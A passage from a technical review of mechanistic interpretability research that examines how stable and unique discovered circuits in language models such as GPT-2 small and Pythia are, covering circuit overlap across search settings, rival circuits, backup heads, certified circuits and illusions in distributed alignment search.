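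A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41% of the results, and "late layers, sparse" for 28%. The median overlap between circuits was 4%.

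Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of just 0.1%. If every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one and all circuits of the same size were identical, Mahale's counts for each size would give a median overlap of only 5% and a mean of 29%. The observed mean, which is more informative than the median, was 14%, about half of what nesting would give, so the searches did disagree about more than size.

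Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. The share of discovered pairs with different statements fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random pairs. Across all sizes, discovered circuits had looked less stable than random ones (73.2% against 67.7%) because every random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches all the heads and MLP blocks, so the rule gives them all the same statement. The discovered circuits' advantage at equal size comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered pairs still had different statements more often than random pairs.

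Standardising one setting would leave most of the disagreement. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement across all sizes from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which selects the prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points.

The circuits might still be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether they answered the same examples correctly, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). But accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, so many could not do the task reliably. Disagreement among those circuits is much weaker evidence about GPT-2 small than about the rule for choosing circuit size.

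These results cover one model and one task. Combinations were also discarded unevenly, so comprehensiveness, a metric for the damage caused by removing a circuit, accounts for 52% of those that remain instead of the planned 25%. Mahale chose the rule for producing statements, but the disagreement stayed between 70% and 77% when its size categories were changed. As of August 2026, a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

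### A case where repeated runs agree

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found much more stable circuits. Their task contrasts prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should be completed with a person, with prompts such as "The bridge was flooded by the", which should be completed with something inanimate. They ran EAP-IG with three random seeds and three sets of prompts on GPT-2 small and on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits from different runs overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful.

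One likely reason is that only the prompts changed, while the method, metric and ablation stayed the same. This fits the small influence of the seed in Mahale's grid. The prompts were also unusually uniform, since they all followed one template and Punzo and colleagues searched only on pairs where the model made the right distinction by a clear margin. Their metric averages over at least 400 nouns of each kind, which should reduce the influence of any one word.

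The circuits were also large, containing between 1.7% and 13% of the edges, so a few changes near the cut-off would have little effect on the overlap. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75, but replacing one in a 1,000-edge circuit makes almost no difference. Punzo and colleagues also merged edges between the same two components, so a shift from a head's query to its key would not count as a change. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

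The agreement was weaker when the task changed slightly. When the final "the" was removed and the answer had to be a named person or thing, the new circuits overlapped with the originals by about 0.4 to 0.7. When the sentences also came from another dataset, the original circuits favored the right kind of name in only 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. Punzo and colleagues therefore don't claim that their circuits are complete or unique.

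### One dataset, several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts can also combine different computations. Suppose a network uses component A on half of the prompts and component B on the other half, and each has an effect of 1 when used and 0 otherwise. Each has an average effect of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2, so its coefficient of variation is 1 even with exact measurements. A search that keeps two components would return {A, B} from almost every sample of prompts, although the network never uses both on the same prompt.

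In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created this situation deliberately. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mixture of addition problems and entity-binding questions, such as which object is in a given box. The table shows the faithfulness of the circuits, each containing 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used for discovery | Addition | Entity binding |
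|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as the separate ones. Of its edges, 55% appeared only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 28% in both. A faithful circuit can therefore combine components from two computations.

The same might happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing details such as the number of names in an IOI sentence or the position of the object in a list. They tested each variant's circuit on the others, giving 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. They counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the test's sampling error as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B,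 the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on the variant for the eighth object.

Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. Its median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. This makes the overlaps from resampling hard to interpret, because circuits with an overlap of about one half may or may not be interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues also got different circuits when they varied how common the words in the prompts were, though this doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism differed.

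To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution. They then cluster prompts with similar lists and find a circuit for each cluster. With mixed tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also kept the variants apart in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two under random splitting. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting, even though they had set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. They treat the clusters as hypotheses because the method depends on EAP-IG's scores reflecting how the model processes each prompt.

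### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the search. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on every subset.
3. Keep a component if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ, to a chosen level of statistical confidence. Exclude it if the search leaves it out with a probability above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

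The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where r is the largest whole number for which p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ. Suppose r examples are substituted. A subset omits all of them, and is therefore unaffected, with probability p^r, so the chance of selecting a component can fall by at most 1 − p^r. If that chance started above τ, it stays above τ − (1 − p^r), which is at least 1/2. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, r is 9.

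This argument proves that most runs would still select the component. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* also states that the decision at threshold τ stays the same, but the proof doesn't establish this. For example, one edit could lower a component's selection rate from 91% to 89%, and with τ = 0.9 the method would then abstain.

The largest guarantees also come from searches on very little data. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues had 100 prompts and used p = 0.99 to get r = 50. Each subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets should be empty, so the votes depend partly on what the search returns when it has no data.

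The resulting circuits were smaller. With EAP-IG as the search method, they reached 100% accuracy on IOI with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On greater-than, they reached the same accuracy with 1.0% of the edges, compared with 4.0%. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best result, which favours their method.

They also tested circuits for individual image classes in the image classifier ResNet-101. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full network 7%. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always gave that class's label would score 100%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is also a questionable account of how the network behaves. For digital watches, the method abstained from including neurons that respond to hands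 and wrists, which Anani and colleagues describe as spurious cues. If the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include them.

### Stability and redundant components

A search for the smallest faithful circuit in the OR network that always breaks ties in favour of A will return {A} from every sample that contains an informative prompt, even though B performs the same function. If the search breaks ties at random, about half of the runs will return {A} and the rest {B}, so the certification procedure will abstain from both and return an empty circuit. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference in stability comes entirely from how the search breaks ties.

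In GPT-2 small, the one-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement was identical in every bootstrap sample and, in a run on the original data, disagreed with the model on 6% of prompts. But when Méloux and colleagues used a version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs, they got 21 different edges and an error of 5%. The first circuit's stability across bootstrap samples is therefore no reason to prefer it to the second as an account of the mechanism.

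Instability undermines the inference, drawn from a single run, that a selected edge belongs to the mechanism or that its alternatives don't. It doesn't refute a claim about an edge's effect, because an edge just below the cut-off can have an accurate score. It is also compatible with sufficiency, as {A} and {B} show.

Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Circuits may vary because the sample is small or the gradients are inaccurate, even if only one circuit would meet the criteria given perfect measurements. Repeating the search with larger datasets can help separate these causes, because disagreement caused by sampling should shrink as the dataset grows, while a tie like the one between {A} and {B} will remain.

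## Searching for rival circuits for the same task

Repeated runs produce different circuits by chance. A more direct test of uniqueness is to find one circuit and then search for another that avoids its edges. Chen and colleagues ran this search on GPT-2 small. Their existence theorem does not establish how common such rival circuits are.

### Penalising reuse

They use DiscoGP with switches on edges only and with zero ablation. Once a first run has found a circuit R, the next run adds a term to the loss:

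overlap loss = (1/|E|) · (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges e in R)

E is the set of all edges, and lₑ is the trainable parameter of the switch on edge e, so σ(lₑ) measures how strongly training favours keeping that edge. This term penalises reusing edges from R but doesn't forbid it. The rest of the loss still rewards correct answers, a small circuit, and a remainder of the network that can't do the task.

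On IOI, the search produced these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so the measured overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Circuits found with different random seeds and no overlap penalty had an overlap of 18.5%.

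The search also found such pairs for several tests of grammatical agreement and for completing Python documentation. Those circuits were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5% to 11%. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, although its IOI circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy.

A and B overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges, with a node overlap of 64%. But A uses 68% of the nodes and B uses 73%, so random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

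### What the circuits have in common

The removal results don't fit the idea that A and B are independent mechanisms. The model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the roughly 30,000 other edges interfere with B. The loss also favors circuits whose removal makes the model fail, which encourages each run to include any essential edges.

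There is good evidence that some shared edges are essential. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with a penalty on reusing edges, and 11 edges still appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, which averaged 929 edges each. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the intersection is small and shrinks as they add runs, but adding runs can never enlarge an intersection.

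The 11 edges alone do the task with over 90% accuracy. All 20 circuits therefore contain the same small working circuit, plus hundreds of edges that differ. A and B probably contain it too, but the low Jaccard overlap makes this shared circuit easy to miss.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues then searched every subset of the 11 edges and found one with three edges that reaches 86.7% accuracy. These edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Deleting them from the 20 larger circuits lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. With all three edges prohibited during the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%.

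*Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that this head lowers the scores of words it attends to, including the correct name in the intact model. The three-edge circuit has an edge into the head's value input, which determines what the head writes, but none into its query or key inputs, which determine where it attends. With those inputs set to zero, its attention can't depend on the words in the prompt. If it spreads its attention evenly, it will suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The circuit may therefore work by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the intact model.

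Removing the edges from the otherwise intact model gave these results:

| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no edge is individually indispensable, but the model needs at least two of the three, just as the OR network needs at least one of its two copies. This pattern is odd for a chain, since cutting one link should stop everything that passes along it. If we cut the head's edge to the output, the head can only act through later components. Yet cutting its value input as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. The edges may have other roles, particularly the one into the first MLP block, but it's hard to see why cutting any pair would then reduce accuracy by almost the same amount. This result needs replication before we rely on it heavily.

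When Chen and colleagues split IOI into its two templates, the search did find sparse circuits without the three edges for each template, and they describe these circuits as highly functional. However, each template is easier than the full task. The answer is always the first name in ABBA ("Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to") and always the second in BABA, where the opening names are reversed. A circuit can therefore solve ABBA by always copying the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits aren't necessarily alternatives to one that solves both templates.

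GPT-2 small may itself use different circuits for different templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt the model answers correctly and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format.

The template circuits also provide evidence of interference. Without the core edges, the full model scores 31.2% on an equal mixture of the two templates, so it can't exceed 62.4% on either one. Among the remaining edges, the search finds much smaller circuits that work well on a single template. Removing edges must therefore have improved performance, and a circuit that works only after this removal is a poor account of what the intact model does.

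### Other search methods

Chen and colleagues also checked the three other main methods. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it tests the heads within each layer. With corrupted activations, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, 174 of which appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when the prompts contained different names, but these circuits performed poorly on IOI, so they are weak evidence about rival faithful circuits.

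The Edge Pruning results are more informative. Chen and colleagues compared the method's usual loss, the KL divergence from the model's full output distribution, with a loss that depends only on the task's answers.

| Task and loss | Average edges | Edges in every run | Lowest overlap between runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, full distribution | 499 | 226 | 0.34 | 96.95% |
| IOI, task only | 320 | 35 | 0.06 | 98.65% |
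| Docstring, full distribution | 3,428 | 1,570 | 0.34 | 88.25% |
| Docstring, task only | 1,749 | 329 | 0.11 | 99.75% |

They interpret the higher overlap as a false appearance of stability, because matching the whole distribution forces the circuit to keep edges unrelated to the task. Another interpretation is that the task loss constrains the circuit very little. A circuit can rank "Mary" above "John" in many ways, including by counting names, but fewer circuits will also reproduce the probabilities of all the other words. The difference in circuit size is too small to explain the gap in overlap. The number of rivals a search finds therefore depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour the circuits have to reproduce.

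The case for disjoint circuits is stronger for single predictions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches for small sets of components that can produce one particular token, starting either from components that the prediction requires or from a random selection. When both searches succeeded, the sets overlapped by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.0004 for random sets, but a fifth of the pairs shared no components. The paper concludes that these predictions are overdetermined, meaning that several sets of components can each produce the token.

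### Different circuits for one copying rule

Bayat Makou and colleagues also find circuits that differ in structure, but they reach a different conclusion. They keep the rule fixed and vary how common the words are. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. A fifth condition samples words from all the bands according to their natural frequency. They run ACDC on three datasets per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtain 75 circuits.

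Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. If the added edges perform a computation specific to their band, accuracy should rise mostly on that band.

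| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Between 81% and 97% of the gain carried over to the other conditions. The supposedly band-specific edges also varied across datasets, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three. They seem to be useful edges that ACDC happened to keep in one condition and replace with different edges in the others.

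The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all conditions include most of the heads known to copy repeated sequences.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, though. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, because the rare-word circuits there weren't systematically larger and the asymmetry reversed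 in four of the five models. Band-specific edges again transferred well (94% to 99%).

Their interchange test is weaker evidence than it seems. They replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band, then checked whether the model gave that prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the choice of bands made almost no difference. But they report results from the layer where the swap worked best, which was near the end of most models. By that layer, the stream may already contain the answer, and two different computations could write it there in the same form.

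A positive control provides better support for the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt signals whether to copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only table lookup, so the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, whereas circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they use such different parts of a small model.

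ACDC gives each edge one switch for all token positions, so the main experiment could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions. The experiment would also reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

How good a circuit looks also depends on which edges the test keeps. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has edges to 100 later components and the circuit includes one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

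For the edges common to all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. Source-level evaluation measures the accuracy of a much larger circuit than the one the search found.

Source-level evaluation would keep most of the model for both rival circuits, because A and B each use around 70% of GPT-2 small's nodes. Chen and colleagues evaluated them at the edge level, so this problem doesn't affect the circuits' 100% accuracy.

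### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup components are another possible source of rival circuits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that removing an attention head, particularly one in a later layer, often does less damage than expected because the computation after it partly compensates. This happens across model sizes and families.

*Copy Suppression* distinguishes two ways the model compensates on IOI when its Name Mover Heads are removed. These heads normally make backup heads attend less to the names and suppressing heads attend more. Without them, the backup heads copy the correct name more strongly and the suppressing heads oppose it less. This weaker suppression restores performance without any new component taking over the copying.

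Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure how much the backup heads matter in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main Name Movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

They also explain why scores from the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose we add C, a third copy of X that no later node reads, to the OR network. On the clean input, B and C have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish the backup from the useless copy. If we remove A first, ablating B lowers the output by 1, but ablating C still does nothing.

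Their method, CoAx, uses this difference. It ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads, then scores the head by how much the effect of ablating it grows. The table shows how well different scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| Exact ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
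| AtP*, intact model | 0.665 |
| Exact ablation, after removing the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* score | 0.938 |
| Growth in exact effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Gradients can therefore find backups almost as well as exact ablation, as long as we compute them both before and after the removal. EAP-IG's poor result here is an experimental finding, because the proof doesn't fully cover that method. Its gradients come from blended inputs, and in the OR network it gives B a score of 1/2 and C a score of 0.

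CoAx requires the researcher to supply the main circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the method depends on starting with the right heads.

Chen and colleagues argue that backups can't explain their rival circuits, because backups stay mostly inactive until something fails, whereas their circuits are all active during normal operation. But they measured accuracy with every edge outside the circuit set to zero, so high accuracy doesn't establish that a circuit contributes when the rest of the model is present.

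### Rivals, samples or products of ablation

Structurally different circuits could be separate mechanisms, different samples of one mechanism, or subnetworks that work only because ablation has removed everything else. The evidence from Chen and colleagues shows that most of the edges in any one IOI circuit are replaceable, but it doesn't establish separate mechanisms, since their circuits depend on a few common edges and the search failed without those edges. The three-edge circuit and the template circuits look more like subnetworks that work only because of ablation.

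Punzo and colleagues also failed to find a separate circuit. After removing their circuit for predicting people or inanimate things, they ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The best new circuits had faithfulness near zero in all four models. Punzo and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a backup circuit spread over many edges, or one that a different objective would find. The removed circuit may also have included edges that any circuit for the task would need.

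The copying experiments suggest that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support two sources of variation, an unstable search and the existence of several small circuits with the same function. They don't claim to have shown that the model contains independent pathways, since showing this would require targeted removal of several circuits. A researcher could remove the unshared edges of circuits A and B from the intact model, first separately and then together. If either set can support the task, removing one should reduce performance only a little, and removing both should reduce it much more.

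The answer may also differ between tasks. In the transfer tests of Rai and colleagues, both circuits in a pair worked on each other's prompts in all nine pairs that involved completing a repeated sequence, which is close to the copying task here, but in only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs. For questions about an object's position in a list, overlap and transfer fell steadily as the positions moved further apart. Changing the structure of a sentence may alter the computation in a way that changing the frequency of a word does not. Mahale's IOI circuits don't look like samples of one mechanism either, because they barely agreed on which prompts they answered correctly, though many were too small to do the task.

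Shared components don't establish a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found large overlaps between circuits for tasks as different as addition and science questions. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the same IOI head can carry different signals on different templates.

### Deciding whether two interpretations are equivalent

These disputes need a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm tests this without requiring anyone to describe the interpretations:

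1. Take two models and make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave its interpretation intact.
2. Compare the internal representations, measuring how well a linear map can turn one model's representations into the other's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. Repeat this n times and count the cases, s, in which it is.
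4. Compute the score 1 − |s/n − 1|, which Sun and Toneva call congruity.

Each repetition makes two comparisons. If the interpretations are equivalent, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. If every model is closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

They tested this on six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. With 100 networks for each algorithm, pairs of networks that used the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them. The low average between families matches earlier findings that they use different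 circuits, although some pairs from different families had higher scores.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that link representations to interpretations. If two interpretations have similar implementations, the models' representations can differ only up to a limit set by several error terms. The reverse bound is looser when an interpretation is vague, because very different networks can then implement it. At the extreme, an interpretation that specifies only inputs and outputs fits every network with the right behaviour.

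The algorithm can't yet determine whether A or B is the correct circuit, because its first step requires us to specify which components are outside the circuit. If we start from A, we treat most of B's edges as irrelevant and may change them freely, and vice versa. The variants meant to preserve the model's interpretation therefore depend on which circuit we already believe is correct.

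## When the intervention itself is learned by gradient descent

The circuits so far consist mostly of whole heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, but a variable of an algorithm may occupy only part of an activation. Swapping the whole activation between two runs would then change other variables too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which part to swap. If the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, researchers take this as evidence that the network represents the variable. But the training optimizes for exactly this result, whether or not the network normally works that way.

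### Learning which direction to swap

DAS uses two inputs, a base b and a source s, with activations h_b and h_s at a chosen place in the network. For a single direction d, a vector of length 1, it replaces h_b with

h_b + d · dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

dᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the difference between the two activations along d. The new activation therefore matches the source along d and the base in every perpendicular direction. To swap a larger subspace, we replace ddᵀ with PPᵀ, where P has orthonormal columns. If those columns span the whole space, this is ordinary activation patching.

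The target comes from the algorithm. We run it on b with the variable set to its value on s, and call the answer y. DAS freezes the network's weights and adjusts P to minimise

L(P) = average over pairs of −log p(y | b, with the swap)

The usual score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), here the share of swaps that produce y.

Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes p AND q to illustrate why an intervention may need to rotate activations before swapping them. The network rotates its two inputs by 20° and answers "true" if the two resulting neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Setting p to true in (0, 1) should change the answer to "true", but replacing the first neuron's value with its value from (1, 1) gives only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate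 and rotate again, the total is 1.88 and the answer changes, because the network represents p along a direction that mixes both neurons.

On the task of comparing two pairs of shapes, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a small trained network, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%, both measured on training data and taken from the best of three runs. Even a perfect score can be misleading. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another. Geiger and colleagues could then split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so it represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

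The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions instead, by training a mask over the rotated dimensions, much as Edge Pruning trains one over edges.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a learned direction can produce the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In their smallest example, a network copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

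Suppose we swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two idle neurons. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. Swapping the third neuron would have given the same output. Here, the difference in the first neuron moves the second from 0 to 2.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP block compresses 3,072 activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP block to carry the order of the names in IOI prompts. Swapping only the component along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, whereas swapping the block's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

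Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three shifts of this size would together change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but the contrast with the whole block doesn't depend on which metric we prefer.

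The reply's main argument is that the proposed test also rejects the third neuron in the small example, which everyone agrees is the causal one. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the part of this neuron's direction that later layers ignore leaves only 20% of its effect, but they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 and has the full effect. The misleading direction leaves the same vector and also passes, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network. That supports Wu and colleagues' broader claim that a direction isn't suspect merely because later layers ignore part of it. Makelov and colleagues also note that rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles, and they consider the distinction meaningful only in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

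### How a part can have more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) starts from a related puzzle. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the entire activation from the source run, even though the entire activation includes the part that DAS swaps.

They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the log odds at the midpoint between the two activations. To first order, swapping everything changes the log odds by w · Δ, and swapping along d changes them by

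e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other effects have a negative sum.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

| Part swapped | Change in the activation | Change in the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
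| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but swapping along the first direction moves the activation by 0.35 in that coordinate, which raises the log odds. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate by the same amount the other way, so the two movements cancel when we swap the whole activation. The first direction has a larger effect on its own because it leaves out this cancellation, which doesn't mean that it isolates the variable better. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 1/2. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues describe.

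For one pair of inputs, the direction halfway between w and Δ always has the largest effect. If the angle between w and Δ is θ, that effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping everything. For many pairs, the average effect along a direction d is dᵀMd, where M is the average of (wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)/2. The largest possible average effect is the largest eigenvalue of M, while swapping everything gives the sum of all the eigenvalues. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked these first-order results with the proof checker Lean.

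The loss determines which of these directions training selects. Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, keeps falling as the probability of y rises towards 1. A direction that makes y more probable than it is in the source run therefore has a lower loss than one that reproduces the source run's output.

### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, the last layer's activation at the final token. The next-token prediction depends only on the readout, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect, which they call T, as changing the whole input. They ran experiments on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept the 1,168 task-model pairs with enough data and a clearly positive T. For each pair, they trained single directions with different losses from the same random starting points.

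- **Cross-entropy** gave effects above T in 1,103 combinations. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model.
- **Squared error aimed at T** ended a median of 3% away from T.
- **Distribution matching** gave median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. This loss comes from CDAS, a variant of DAS by Bao and colleagues that matches the source run's whole next-token distribution.

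The network, the data and the starting points were the same, so the loss must account for the difference. The geometry also predicted the largest effect a direction could have. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the mean change in activation was 79.7°, and the formula gives a maximum effect of 3.3 times T at that angle. The prediction was computed separately for each task before training, and it was typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect a direct search could find.

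On held-out IOI templates with two names, cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 13 cases, though the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction. All 84 results were also above T on pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, so a confounded variable doesn't explain the excess.

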